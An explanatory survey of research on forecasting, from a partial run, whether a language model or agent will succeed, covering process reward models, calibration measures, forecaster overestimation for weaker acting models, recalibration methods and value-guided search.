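# Can one model predict another model's success from a partial run?

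## What is being forecast, and how forecasts are scored

Language models now work on tasks that take many steps, such as proving a theorem or repairing a program, and often nobody knows the result until the last step. Outcome prediction means estimating, partway through a task, how likely the model is to succeed. The estimate usually comes from a second language model or from a separate small classifier trained on earlier attempts.

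A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that had to repair a library function that returned file paths with backslashes instead of forward slashes. By step 20 the agent had written a script that reproduced the bug. At step 23 it fixed the bug by changing one line of source code, and it then kept testing until step 45. A second model that saw the run only up to step 15, eight steps before the fix, would have to estimate how likely the agent was to fix the bug.

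The acting model is the agent, or the language model inside it. The forecaster is whatever makes the forecast. A run is one attempt at one task, from start to finish. The prefix is the part of the run that exists when the forecaster makes the forecast. Here the prefix is the first 15 steps of a run that will last 45 steps.

### The success probability

Write c_t for the prefix up to step t, including the task itself, and π for the acting model. The quantity to forecast is the success probability:

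q_t^π = Pr(final answer correct | prefix c_t, acting model π)

For a coding task, "correct" means that the finished code passes the benchmark's tests. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) describes the success probability at step t in practical terms, as the share of attempts that succeed when the run is frozen at that step and the same acting model finishes it many times. The acting model's own confidence may differ from this share. The success probability can rise or fall during a run, for example rising after a useful test result and falling after a harmful edit.

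The probability that a partial run will succeed depends on π, the model that finishes it, so a forecaster that reads only the prefix has to guess, in effect, which model that is. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models, one of 1.5 billion parameters and one of 4 billion, work on the same problem about complex numbers. Their texts are mathematically identical up to the point where both correctly conclude that the unknown number must lie either on the imaginary axis or on a circle of radius 2 around the origin. They then have to find the shortest distance to the point (1, 1). The larger model uses the fact that the point lies inside the circle and subtracts √2 from 2. The smaller model switches to a trigonometric substitution, goes wrong in the calculation and fails. The paper puts the probability of success from the shared prefix near 1 for the larger model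 and near 0 for the smaller. This one example is enough to show that the probability depends on the model, but not how common such gaps are. *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about whole tasks and adds that the probability changes as a model trains.

The success probability can't be observed directly, so the standard method is to estimate it by sampling rollouts, which are continuations from the prefix to the end. If K of N rollouts succeed, the estimate is K/N. This estimate is right on average, but *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) notes that grading the rollouts requires the correct answer. Researchers can therefore use rollouts to train or check a forecaster, but they can't use them to estimate success on a live task whose answer is unknown.

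The estimate is also rough. Its standard error is √(q(1−q)/N), which is largest when q is one half. With 8 successes in 16 rollouts, the estimate is 0.50 and the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) = 0.125, so the true value could easily be 0.3 or 0.7. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts. The formula assumes independent rollouts, but *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that rollouts from the same starting point are correlated, so extra rollouts reduce the error by less than the formula predicts.

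The formula misleads at the extremes. Zero successes in 16 attempts gives an apparent error of zero, but a model that solves a task 17% of the time will fail all 16 attempts about one time in twenty. With 8 attempts, it will fail them all more than one time in five. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this noise by training a model on the success count itself. The model outputs an estimate of the success probability and a second number for how reliable that estimate is. Training penalises confident estimates that poorly fit the observed K successes in N attempts.

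Labeling prefixes with repeated rollouts takes a lot of computation for agents. Sixteen rollouts from step 15 of a 45-step run require roughly 480 more steps to label one prefix. Shi and colleagues instead label every prefix with the final result of its run, which amounts to N = 1. Each label is then only a success or failure, and a classifier must be fitted to thousands of runs to produce probabilities. Because those runs come from many different agents, its estimates are closer to an average agent's chance of success than to that of the particular agent being forecast.

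### Judging a step and forecasting an outcome

Much of the relevant research is about process reward models, which score each step of a solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, distinguishes two kinds of model covered by this term. A step judge assesses whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts whether the solution will end in the right answer. Their scores can differ for the same step. The small model's trigonometric substitution was valid, so a step judge should pass it, but a value model for that acting model should have marked it down.

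The two jobs became mixed because human annotation was expensive. Early process reward models learned from human annotators who checked each step. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with rollouts. A separate "completer" model finished the solution eight times from each step, and the step's label depended on how many of those finishes were right. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) then reduced the sampling by using a binary search to find the first error instead of sampling from every step.

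Labels made this way reflect how often the completer succeeds, even if the scorer later has to assess a different model. A soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed, while a hard label counts a step as good if even one rollout succeeds. The Math-Shepherd scorer was trained on hard labels. Under the hard rule, a step from which the completer succeeds 17% of the time will be labelled good about three times in four. Park, Greenewald and colleagues found in *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) that process reward models often overestimate success, and such lenient labels may be one reason.

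The Qwen team compared scorers trained on three kinds of label. One was trained on 860,000 rollout-labelled samples, another on the same solutions with each step judged by a large language model, and the third on about 264,000 human-labelled samples. On a test of finding the first wrong step, the average F1 score (a balance between catching errors and passing sound solutions, out of 100) was 40.1 for rollout labels, 46.5 for the language-model judge and 56.5 for human labels. When the scorers had to pick the best of eight finished solutions, the order reversed, with accuracies of 65.9% for rollout labels, 65.3% for the language-model judge and 64.9% for human labels. These gaps are much smaller than those on error-finding, and a majority vote among the eight answers did better than any of the scorers, at 66.2%. Rollout labels are a poor substitute for checking steps, but they can still be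 used for forecasts because they measure the outcome directly.

Agents are harder for a step judge because their individual steps often aren't clearly right or wrong, although whether the run will succeed still has a clear answer. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent on a website can click the wrong button and then go back. It may also have to leave the page it needs so that it can log in, a necessary step that looks like a detour.

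### Ranking and calibration

A forecaster can rank runs well but assign them inaccurate probabilities. The table illustrates this with four invented runs, and the right-hand columns show the same runs with every forecast halved.

| Run | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Halved forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | success (1) | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.3025 |
| B | 0.8 | failure (0) | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
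| C | 0.6 | success (1) | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.3 | failure (0) | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.325 | 0.244 |

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In the table, runs A and C succeeded and runs B and D failed, which gives four pairs of one success and one failure. The forecaster ranks A above both B and D, and ranks C above D but below B. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

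Halving the forecasts changes none of these comparisons, so the AUROC stays at 0.75. But the mean forecast drops from 0.65 to 0.325, while the actual success rate is 0.5. Someone who stops every run with a forecast under 0.5 would have stopped only D, which was going to fail, under the original forecasts. With the halved forecasts, they would stop all four runs and lose both successes.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 80% of the runs given an 80% forecast should succeed. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and the ability to tell successes from failures. The original forecasts score 0.225 and the halved ones 0.244, both only slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 0.5 every time.

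Expected calibration error measures only calibration. It sorts forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, takes the gap between the mean forecast and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of runs. The result depends on the choice of bins. Ten equal bins put each of the four runs in its own bin and give an error of 0.40, while two bins split at 0.5 give 0.15. Real tests have many more runs, which reduces this problem. Park and colleagues also note that a forecaster that always returns the average success rate gets a perfect score of zero. Always answering 0.5 would score zero on these four runs, but its AUROC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance at ranking successes above failures.

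Raghu and colleagues found a real case much like the invented one. They asked an agent built on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, for its confidence at each step of 201 customer-service tasks, and the answers clustered at 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. Rescaling those numbers to fit the observed success rates changed the AUROC by only 0.010. On a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, the same rescaling improved the forecasts by 5.67 points, from far worse than forecasting the average success rate for every run to 0.008 points better. The rescaled probabilities were therefore about right on average but almost no help to an overseer trying to identify which runs would succeed.

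A good AUROC can also be misleading. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a forecaster can achieve one by identifying hard tasks, without detecting anything about the run in progress.

### Who makes the forecast, and from what

The acting model can forecast its own success by writing down a number, since it already has the whole prefix in its context. Without special training, that number may be little better than chance. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, measured AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58 for a 7-billion-parameter agent in three simulated environments. The timing of the forecast also matters. *Last Step Matters: Early Uncertainty Cannot Predict Failure in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.85 for agents' stated confidence at the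 final step, across 15 pairings of model and benchmark, but by then the work is already done.

A separate language model reads the text of the prefix, which includes the task, the actions and the tool outputs. A weaker model takes little compute to run but may be unable to follow the work. The main reason to use a model from another family is that it may make different mistakes from the acting model. Neither has direct information about how capable the acting model is unless someone supplies it.

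One way to supply it is with a list of past results. The forecaster in *V0* reads the new task and a record of earlier tasks that the acting model passed or failed, but not the current run. The record has to be long, because with 32 past results the forecaster ranked tasks for a given model barely better than chance, at an AUROC of 0.538, while with 512 it reached 0.733.

Small classifiers take numbers computed from the prefix as input. Shi and colleagues use ensembles of decision trees whose inputs are counts of edits, tests and errors; signs of stalling, such as repeated actions; and compressed statistics of the words in the task and the tool output. The classifier runs in well under a millisecond per step. On some benchmarks, the inputs also include how much the agent's work overlaps with the reference solution, which is available only if somebody has already solved the task.

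A probe is also a small classifier, but its input is the acting model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. It can pick up information that does not appear in the model's written output. However, it requires access to those activations, which outsiders rarely have for commercial systems, and it is specific to the model it was trained on.

### What the forecasts are for

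Forecasts were first used for search. A system can generate several candidate solutions and keep the one with the highest score. It can also run a beam search, in which it extends a few partial solutions by one step in several ways, scores the results, keeps the best few and repeats. Only the order of the scores matters in search, so the forecaster doesn't need to be well calibrated.

Using forecasts to save compute usually requires accurate probabilities. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a chance C of at least one success is log(1−C)/log(1−p), rounded up. Park and colleagues use this formula to set budgets. For a 95% chance, a task with p = 0.2 needs 14 attempts. A forecaster that estimates p at 0.5 for the same task will allow only 5, which gives a 67% chance of success. Overestimating p is the more harmful error because it leaves hard tasks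 with too few attempts.

The cost of evaluation is reason enough to want early forecasts. Shi and colleagues quote June 2026 figures of between $715 and $935 for each of three frontier models to complete one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. A pass over the multimodal version cost $2,270 for one of them, and a team developing an agent may repeat such passes dozens of times. If a forecaster can predict the result of a 45-step run at step 23, stopping there saves the cost of the last 22 steps, provided that the forecaster's errors do not distort the agent's final score.

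In oversight, the overseer uses the forecast to decide whether to let a run continue, check it or hand it to a human. No one has the correct answer to check against, and the overseer may be weaker than the acting model. A threshold such as "hand over below 30%" is meaningful only if the probabilities are calibrated. When a monitor stops a run because it looks bad, nobody learns how it would have ended. Raghu and colleagues have a method for scoring forecasts on runs that hit a fixed step limit, but it does not cover runs stopped for this reason. An overseer who wants to know whether the low forecasts were right has to let some of those runs finish.

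## One process reward model scoring six different models

A process reward model that reads only a prefix gives that prefix the same score no matter which model will finish it. Park and colleagues measured how far such scores differed from the actual success rates of six acting models. Their main forecaster was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025. Park and colleagues treated its scores, which run from 0 to 1, as probabilities of success.

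Two of the acting models were Meta's general-purpose Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Two were Qwen mathematics models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion. The last two were a Llama and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the long reasoning of its R1 model. The problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, and from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose 60 problems are much harder.

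Each acting model wrote eight solutions per problem. From every step of every solution, the same model then wrote eight continuations, and the share that reached the right answer served as the success rate for that prefix. Eight continuations give only a rough estimate for one prefix, but the noise mostly averages out over a bin of many prefixes.

The table shows the share of problems each model solved in a single attempt, and the expected calibration error of the scores before and after Park and colleagues recalibrated them.

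| Acting model | MATH500 solved | Error before | Error after | AIME solved | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |
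| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |

The 0.508 for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME means that scores and success rates differed by about 51 percentage points on average. Nearly all of this was overestimation. Park and colleagues also computed a version of the Brier score that counts only scores that were too high, and here it made up 97% of the total.

### Are weaker models overestimated more?

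Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worse for weaker acting models and for harder problems. Their MATH500 results broadly fit the claim about weaker models. The error falls from 0.279 to 0.098 as the share of problems solved rises from 22.6% to 79.9%, and only R1-Llama-8B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B are out of order.

On AIME the order nearly reverses. Llama-3.2-1B solved almost no problems and has the smallest error, while R1-Qwen-7B solved the most and has the largest. Model strength can't fully explain the differences, because R1-Llama-8B solved fewer AIME problems than either Qwen mathematics model but has a larger error than both.

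Part of the explanation is that when nearly all scores are too high, the calibration error is roughly the average score minus the average success rate. If we use the share of problems solved as the success rate, the forecaster's average score on AIME works out to about 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.65 for R1-Qwen-7B. The forecaster apparently gave low scores to many of the small model's steps, which kept the error small. It gave the reasoning model's steps much higher scores, although most of those runs failed too.

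Average calibration error, which the same paper reports, supports this reading. Unlike expected calibration error, it weights all bins equally, however few prefixes they hold. On AIME, it is 0.492 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.368 for R1-Qwen-7B, so the error is again larger for the weaker model. A given score probably overstates a weak model's chances by more, but the reasoning models receive far more of the high scores. The two measures can be compared only on AIME, because the paper lists identical values for them on MATH500 before recalibration.

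It is less clear why the reasoning models receive so many high scores. Park and colleagues point out that the forecaster ignores which model is acting, which would explain why it overestimates weak models but not the AIME result. The forecaster's training may be one cause. Zhang and colleagues started from hard labels, which mark a step as correct if at least one rollout from it succeeds. They then kept only the solutions where a large language model checked each step and agreed on where the error was. These labels mostly reflect whether a step is sound, and a model can take a sound first step on an AIME problem but still have little chance of solving it.

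Unfamiliar text is another possible cause. The training solutions came from Qwen's own mathematics models, so the forecaster may have been trained on little long reasoning in the style of R1. Any limit on answer length would also cause sound but unfinished reasoning to be counted as failure. These explanations are conjectures.

The pattern also depends on the forecaster. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) measured the same six acting models using Park and colleagues' published dataset. With the Qwen forecaster, the two R1 models again had the largest AIME errors, 0.765 and 0.770. With the Math-Shepherd forecaster, they had the smallest, 0.220 each, while the other four ranged from 0.295 to 0.528.

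The size of the errors is also uncertain. For the same Qwen forecaster, Ma and colleagues report an error of 0.440 for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, while Park and colleagues report 0.279. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the figures are 0.770 and 0.508. A different choice of bins can't fully explain the gap, because the Brier score, which uses no bins, is also higher in Ma and colleagues' results, at 0.716 against 0.414 for the AIME case. Both papers still report severe overestimation.

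### Two sources of error

A score can be wrong because the forecaster is inaccurate, or because it learned from a model with different abilities. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate these with a short equation. Let r be the score of a prefix. Let q₁ be the success probability if the model that supplied the training rollouts finishes the run, and q₂ the success probability if the new acting model finishes it. Subtracting q₁ and adding it back gives:

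r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

The term r − q₁ is the forecaster's error about the model it learned from, and q₁ − q₂ is the difference between the two models' chances of success from the same prefix.

Suppose that a strong model supplied the training rollouts, and that from some prefix it finishes 12 of 16 continuations correctly. A weak model finishes 4 of 16. The estimates are then q₁ = 0.75 and q₂ = 0.25. If the forecaster gives the prefix 0.80, it is off by 0.05 for the strong model and by 0.55 for the weak one:

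0.80 − 0.25 = (0.80 − 0.75) + (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.05 + 0.50

More training data from the strong model could remove the forecaster's error of 0.05 but not the difference of 0.50 between the models. If the weak model had supplied the rollouts and the strong model were acting, the difference would be −0.50, and even a forecaster with no error about the weak model would be too pessimistic by 0.50. The difference is estimated from rollouts, and with 16 from each model its standard error is about 0.15.

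The equation holds by construction, so it doesn't show which source of error is larger in practice. Park and colleagues' results allow a partial check. Qwen-2.5-7B, one of their six acting models, supplied some of the rollouts used to train the forecaster, so q₁ − q₂ should be small for it, although a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied rollouts too. The forecaster's error for Qwen-2.5-7B is 0.098 on MATH500, the lowest of the six, but 0.355 on AIME. Much of the AIME error therefore seems to come from the forecaster itself, which overestimated Qwen-2.5-7B on these harder problems despite having trained on its rollouts.

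Qiao and colleagues tested the two sources separately, using models that solve problems containing images. They trained a forecaster on rollouts from the InternVL2.5 family. Its errors centred on zero when the problems came from a familiar collection and the success rates came from the same rollout data. The errors were much larger on a geometry collection left out of training.

They then switched to a weak acting model, the 2-billion-parameter InternVL2.5-2B, and ran 16 continuations from each prefix. The scores were now too high on average on a familiar geometry collection, and more so on an unfamiliar one, MathVision. The geometry result is better evidence that the change of model caused the bias, because the MathVision problems were new as well.

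### Correcting the scores

The simplest corrections adjust the score without looking at the prefix again. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by a single number T, chosen to fit observed outcomes. With T = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75, and with T = 4 it becomes 0.63. No value of T brings the score below 0.5, so temperature scaling can't correct a score of 0.90 for a prefix that succeeds one time in ten.

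Two other methods can make larger changes. Histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate observed in its bin, and isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. But these methods also use only the score, so an easy algebra prefix that succeeds 80% of the time and an AIME prefix that succeeds 10% of the time get the same corrected value if both have a score of 0.90. Park and colleagues found that simple methods typically failed on AIME but often helped with weak models such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose scores were too high nearly everywhere.

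Their own correction, quantile regression, lets the forecaster use the content of the prefix. It has four steps:

1. The acting model writes eight solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH training set.
2. From every prefix of those solutions, the same acting model writes eight continuations, and the share of correct ones becomes the training target.
3. A new output layer replaces the forecaster's old one and produces three numbers: estimates of the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. All three start out equal to the original score.
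4. Training adjusts this layer and a small set of added weights, using a penalty that treats overestimates and underestimates differently.

For the 10% quantile, the penalty for an overestimate is nine times that for an underestimate of the same size. The penalty is lowest when the true success probability falls below the forecast in 10% of cases, so this output is a cautious lower estimate. The 50% output is the median, and Park and colleagues used it to measure calibration.

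The correction reduced the AIME error for R1-Qwen-7B from 0.508 to 0.069, even though the training used no AIME problems. For Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, the error fell from 0.279 to 0.094. But the correction requires a lot of data from each acting model. It uses 500 problems, with eight solutions per problem and eight continuations per step. Solutions often have 20 or more steps, so this comes to roughly 640,000 continuations.

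A low calibration error is also easier to achieve on AIME, because the acting models fail most of the problems and a forecaster can do well by always predicting a low chance of success. Llama-3.2-1B solved only 0.4% of the problems, so the calibration error of 0.004 for that model mostly shows that the forecaster learned to predict failure.

Ma and colleagues had less success with quantile regression. Their version left an error of 0.433 on AIME for R1-Qwen-7B, compared with 0.069 in the original paper. They trained only a layer on top of the forecaster's fixed internal activations, which may explain part of the gap.

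They propose a different correction based on optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one probability distribution into another. For each prefix, their model learns a curve that gives the success probability at any quantile. The curve can't fall as the quantile rises, so the 80% estimate is never below the 70% one, as can happen when quantiles are trained separately. With the Qwen forecaster, this method reduced the AIME error by an average of 52% across the six acting models, although the error for R1-Qwen-7B was still 0.423. With Math-Shepherd, it increased the AIME error by an average of 48%. A correction fitted to MATH problems can therefore increase the error on harder ones, even when the acting model stays the same.

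All of these corrections need outcomes from the new acting model. Li and colleagues' method does not, but it estimates reliability using rollouts from the old model, so Qiao and colleagues classify it as not correcting for the change of acting model. In their tests, its average calibration error was 0.286, slightly higher than the 0.257 of an ordinary process reward model.

Qiao and colleagues try to correct for a new acting model without any outcomes from it. They give the forecaster 20 output layers, each of which scores a prefix separately. A second network learns from held-out rollouts how much weight to give each score for a given prefix. The last step shifts weight towards the lower scores by multiplying each weight by exp(−r/β), where r is the score and β is a constant set to 0.05.

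This value shifts the weight strongly toward lower scores. If two output layers start with equal weights and give scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the lower score ends up with exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55, times as much weight as the higher one. The final score is about 0.604, compared with a plain average of 0.70.

This makes the forecast more cautious, but it adds no information about the acting model. The new forecast is a weighted average of the 20 scores, so it can never fall below the lowest of them. If all of them lie between 0.7 and 0.8 and the weak model's true chance is 0.25, the forecast will still be at least 0.45 too high. A strong model gets the same reduction from the same prefix, even if the original score was right for it or too low. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can only lower the forecast and that the best value of β varies between datasets and acting models.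 Choosing β well would require some known outcomes.

The method still helped in their tests. For Qwen3-VL-8B, an acting model from outside the InternVL family, it reduced the average calibration error over four benchmarks from 0.226 to 0.158 without using any of that model's outcomes.

Another of their experiments suggests how much it helps to have outcomes from the acting model itself. For InternVL3-8B, the cautious method had an average error of 0.186 when all its training rollouts came from older models. The error fell to 0.126 when the researchers relabelled the held-out fifth of the data with rollouts from InternVL3-8B. With the same relabelled data, quantile regression had an error of 0.187 and temperature scaling 0.290. The cautious method therefore did about as well without new outcomes as quantile regression did with them, although Qiao and colleagues had to build their own version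 of quantile regression for problems with images.

### What an overestimate costs

Park and colleagues used the forecasts to decide how many solutions to sample for each problem, with the formula N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability that one sample is correct and C is the target probability that at least one is. For C = 0.99, a forecast of 0.5 leads to 7 samples. If the true probability is 0.1, those 7 samples contain a correct answer only about 52% of the time (1 − 0.9⁷), and reaching 99% takes 44 samples.

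Even a forecast that is right on average can lead to too few samples. Suppose that among problems with a forecast of 0.5, half have a true success probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, but 7 samples per problem give an average success rate of about 76%, because 7 samples are too few for the hard half. Park and colleagues therefore use the 10% quantile in the formula instead of an average. Ma and colleagues average the chance of success over the whole range of likely probabilities, which would lead to 38 samples in this example.

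In the main experiment, Park and colleagues set C to 0.99 and allowed up to 64 samples per problem. The forecaster saw only the problem, before the acting model had written anything. The table shows results for three of the acting models, with the average number of samples in brackets.

| Acting model and benchmark | One sample | Original forecasts | Recalibrated forecasts | Always 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
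| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 22.6% | 22.8% (1.0) | 46.2% (40.8) | 47.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 79.9% | 79.9% (1.0) | 83.7% (15.0) | 85.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 75.6% | 75.7% (1.0) | 85.7% (20.1) | 86.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AIME | 8.9% | 9.2% (1.2) | 18.9% (58.2) | 11.7% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 14.1% | 14.3% (1.2) | 18.0% (61.7) | 26.7% |

The original forecasts were useless for this purpose. They led to the same number of samples for every acting model, about one per problem, because the forecaster could not tell the models apart. The formula allows a single sample only if the forecast is at least 0.99. An average of 1.2 samples on AIME means that at least three quarters of the problems had such a forecast, although the best acting model solved only 14% of the AIME problems. A model trained to find faulty steps may give a high score when there are no steps yet.

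Recalibration restored most of the lost accuracy on MATH500. For R1-Qwen-7B, about 20 samples per problem did nearly as well as 64. Park and colleagues also report that the method used about four times as many samples on the hardest MATH500 problems as on the easiest. On AIME, it saved almost no samples. At these settings, any problem with a cautious forecast below about 7% gets all 64 samples, and most AIME problems apparently did. Recalibrated forecasts did better on AIME than a fixed 64 samples for one model in the table and worse for the other, but these differences are hard to interpret with only 60 problems.

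Recalibration helped less when the original forecasts were less inflated. With Math-Shepherd's uncorrected forecasts, R1-Qwen-7B used 5.5 samples per problem on MATH500 and reached 81.4% accuracy. With recalibrated forecasts, it used almost three times as many samples and reached 82.1%.

Park and colleagues used recalibration only to set the number of samples. They picked the best sample with the forecaster's original scores, because picking a solution, like guiding a search, requires only a correct ranking. Recalibration can't correct a bad ranking. R1-Qwen-7B scored 75.6% on MATH500 with a single sample per problem. Choosing among 64 samples with a third forecaster, ReasonEval-7B, lowered its accuracy to 62.8%, and using recalibration to set the number of samples raised it only to 70.2%.

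Park and colleagues also tested forecasts made partway through a solution, in a beam search that used the recalibrated scores to decide how many continuations to try. On MATH500, R1-Qwen-7B reached 87.4% accuracy with 37% of the usual number of continuations, compared with 82.8% for the full search. For Llama-3.2-1B, the same method reduced the number of continuations by only 1%, and accuracy was 53.2%, compared with 53.6% for the full search. Each result comes from a single trial, and the experiment did not include a search controlled by the original scores, so it can't show how much of the gain came from recalibration.

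## Value models that steer a model they were not trained on

A value model can guide an acting model even if its forecasts for that model are far off, because a search only needs the partial solutions ranked in the right order. Suppose a value model trained on a strong model's runs scores three partial solutions to one problem at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. A weaker acting model's chances of success from those same points are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Every forecast is at least 0.4 too high, but the search still picks the best branch.

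In their equation, Qiao and colleagues separate out the difference between two models' chances of success. This difference harms a search only when it changes the order of the branches. For example, a trigonometric substitution may be the best branch for a model that can carry out the calculation and the worst for one that can't.

### One step of a guided search

*MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) guides small teams of language-model agents that take turns. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the team has a reader, a planner, a solver and a verifier. A separate scorer assigns each partial run a number based on the question and all the messages so far.

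Suppose a beam search keeps three partial runs between turns. The reader starts from the question alone and writes five candidate messages. The planner, solver and verifier then take their turns in order, and each writes five messages for each of the three runs kept from the turn before, which makes 15 runs. The scorer rates the runs after every turn, and the highest-rated finished run supplies the answer. The four turns take 5 + 15 + 15 + 15 = 50 messages, compared with four for a single unguided run.

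Monte Carlo tree search, which gave the best results in most of their tests, can return to branches that it passed over earlier. It starts again from the question ten times, and at each fork it follows the branch with the highest value of

average score + c√(ln(1 + N)/(1 + n))

Here n is the number of earlier visits to that branch, N is the number of visits to all branches at the fork, and c is a constant. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. The beam search uses only the order of the scores, but tree search averages them and adds this term, so their size has some influence too.

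Yazdani and colleagues ran tree searches to train the scorer, using agents built on Qwen2.5-1.5B and questions with known answers. Each finished run counted as +1 or −1, and each message's value was the average over the runs that passed through it. The scorer then learned from pairs of messages written at the same point in a run. The training penalty for each pair is −log σ(V⁺ − V⁻), where V⁺ is the score it gives the message with the higher average, V⁻ is the score it gives the other, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. The penalty is 0.13 when V⁺ is 2 higher than V⁻ and 2.13 when it is 2 lower.

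Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the ranking penalty, so these scores aren't probabilities. Yazdani and colleagues also trained a scorer to reproduce the averages themselves. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, training with the ranking penalty gave better search results than training on the averages on all four benchmarks, by 9.6 points on GSM8K and by 0.3 to 1.2 points on the others.

### Changing the acting model

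Yazdani and colleagues then replaced the Qwen agents with agents built on Llama-3.2-3B, without changing the 7-billion-parameter scorer. For comparison, they ran the same tree search using the agents' own likelihood, which is the average log-probability the acting model gave to the words of each message. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and LogiQA tests logical reasoning about short texts.

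| Benchmark | Qwen, own likelihood | Qwen, scorer | Gain | Llama, own likelihood | Llama, scorer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.5 | 82.9 | 20.4 | 64.1 | 75.3 | 11.2 |
| MATH | 42.5 | 51.8 | 9.3 | 43.4 | 52.1 | 8.7 |
| MMLU | 60.5 | 75.2 | 14.7 | 61.9 | 74.9 | 13.0 |
| LogiQA | 36.5 | 45.5 | 9.0 | 37.4 | 46.1 | 8.7 |

On three benchmarks, the Llama agents gained almost as much as the Qwen agents, whose runs had trained the scorer. On GSM8K, they gained about half as much. But the Llama agents were only slightly more capable, scoring 4 to 8 points higher than the Qwen agents in a single unguided run. The scorer was also larger than either acting model, so these results don't show whether a weak scorer can guide a strong model.

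Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, come closer to that case. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter scorer on runs of Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and used it to guide three stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo. At each step, the agent proposes five actions and carries out the one the scorer picks. In WebShop, the agent must buy a product that fits a description, and it scores between 0 and 1 depending on how well the purchase matches. In HotPotQA, it answers questions by looking things up in Wikipedia.

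| Acting model | WebShop, alone | WebShop, guided | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

All the models improved, but the stronger ones mostly improved less. Each test set had only 100 tasks, so the smallest gains could be chance. On WebShop, the four agents scored between 0.30 and 0.58 without guidance and between 0.60 and 0.64 with it. The scorer's choices may have affected the final result more than the ability of the model proposing actions.

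Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their training searches were too short to give accurate action values, so they trained the scorer only to prefer the action on the best path found over the lowest-valued alternative at the same point. On new pairs from Phi-3-mini's runs, it preferred the right action 83% of the time on WebShop and 67% on HotPotQA, where guessing would give 50%. Even this modest accuracy was enough to improve the agents. On HotPotQA, GPT-4o-mini reached 0.46 with a scorer trained on its own runs and only slightly lower, 0.44, with the scorer trained on Phi-3-mini's.

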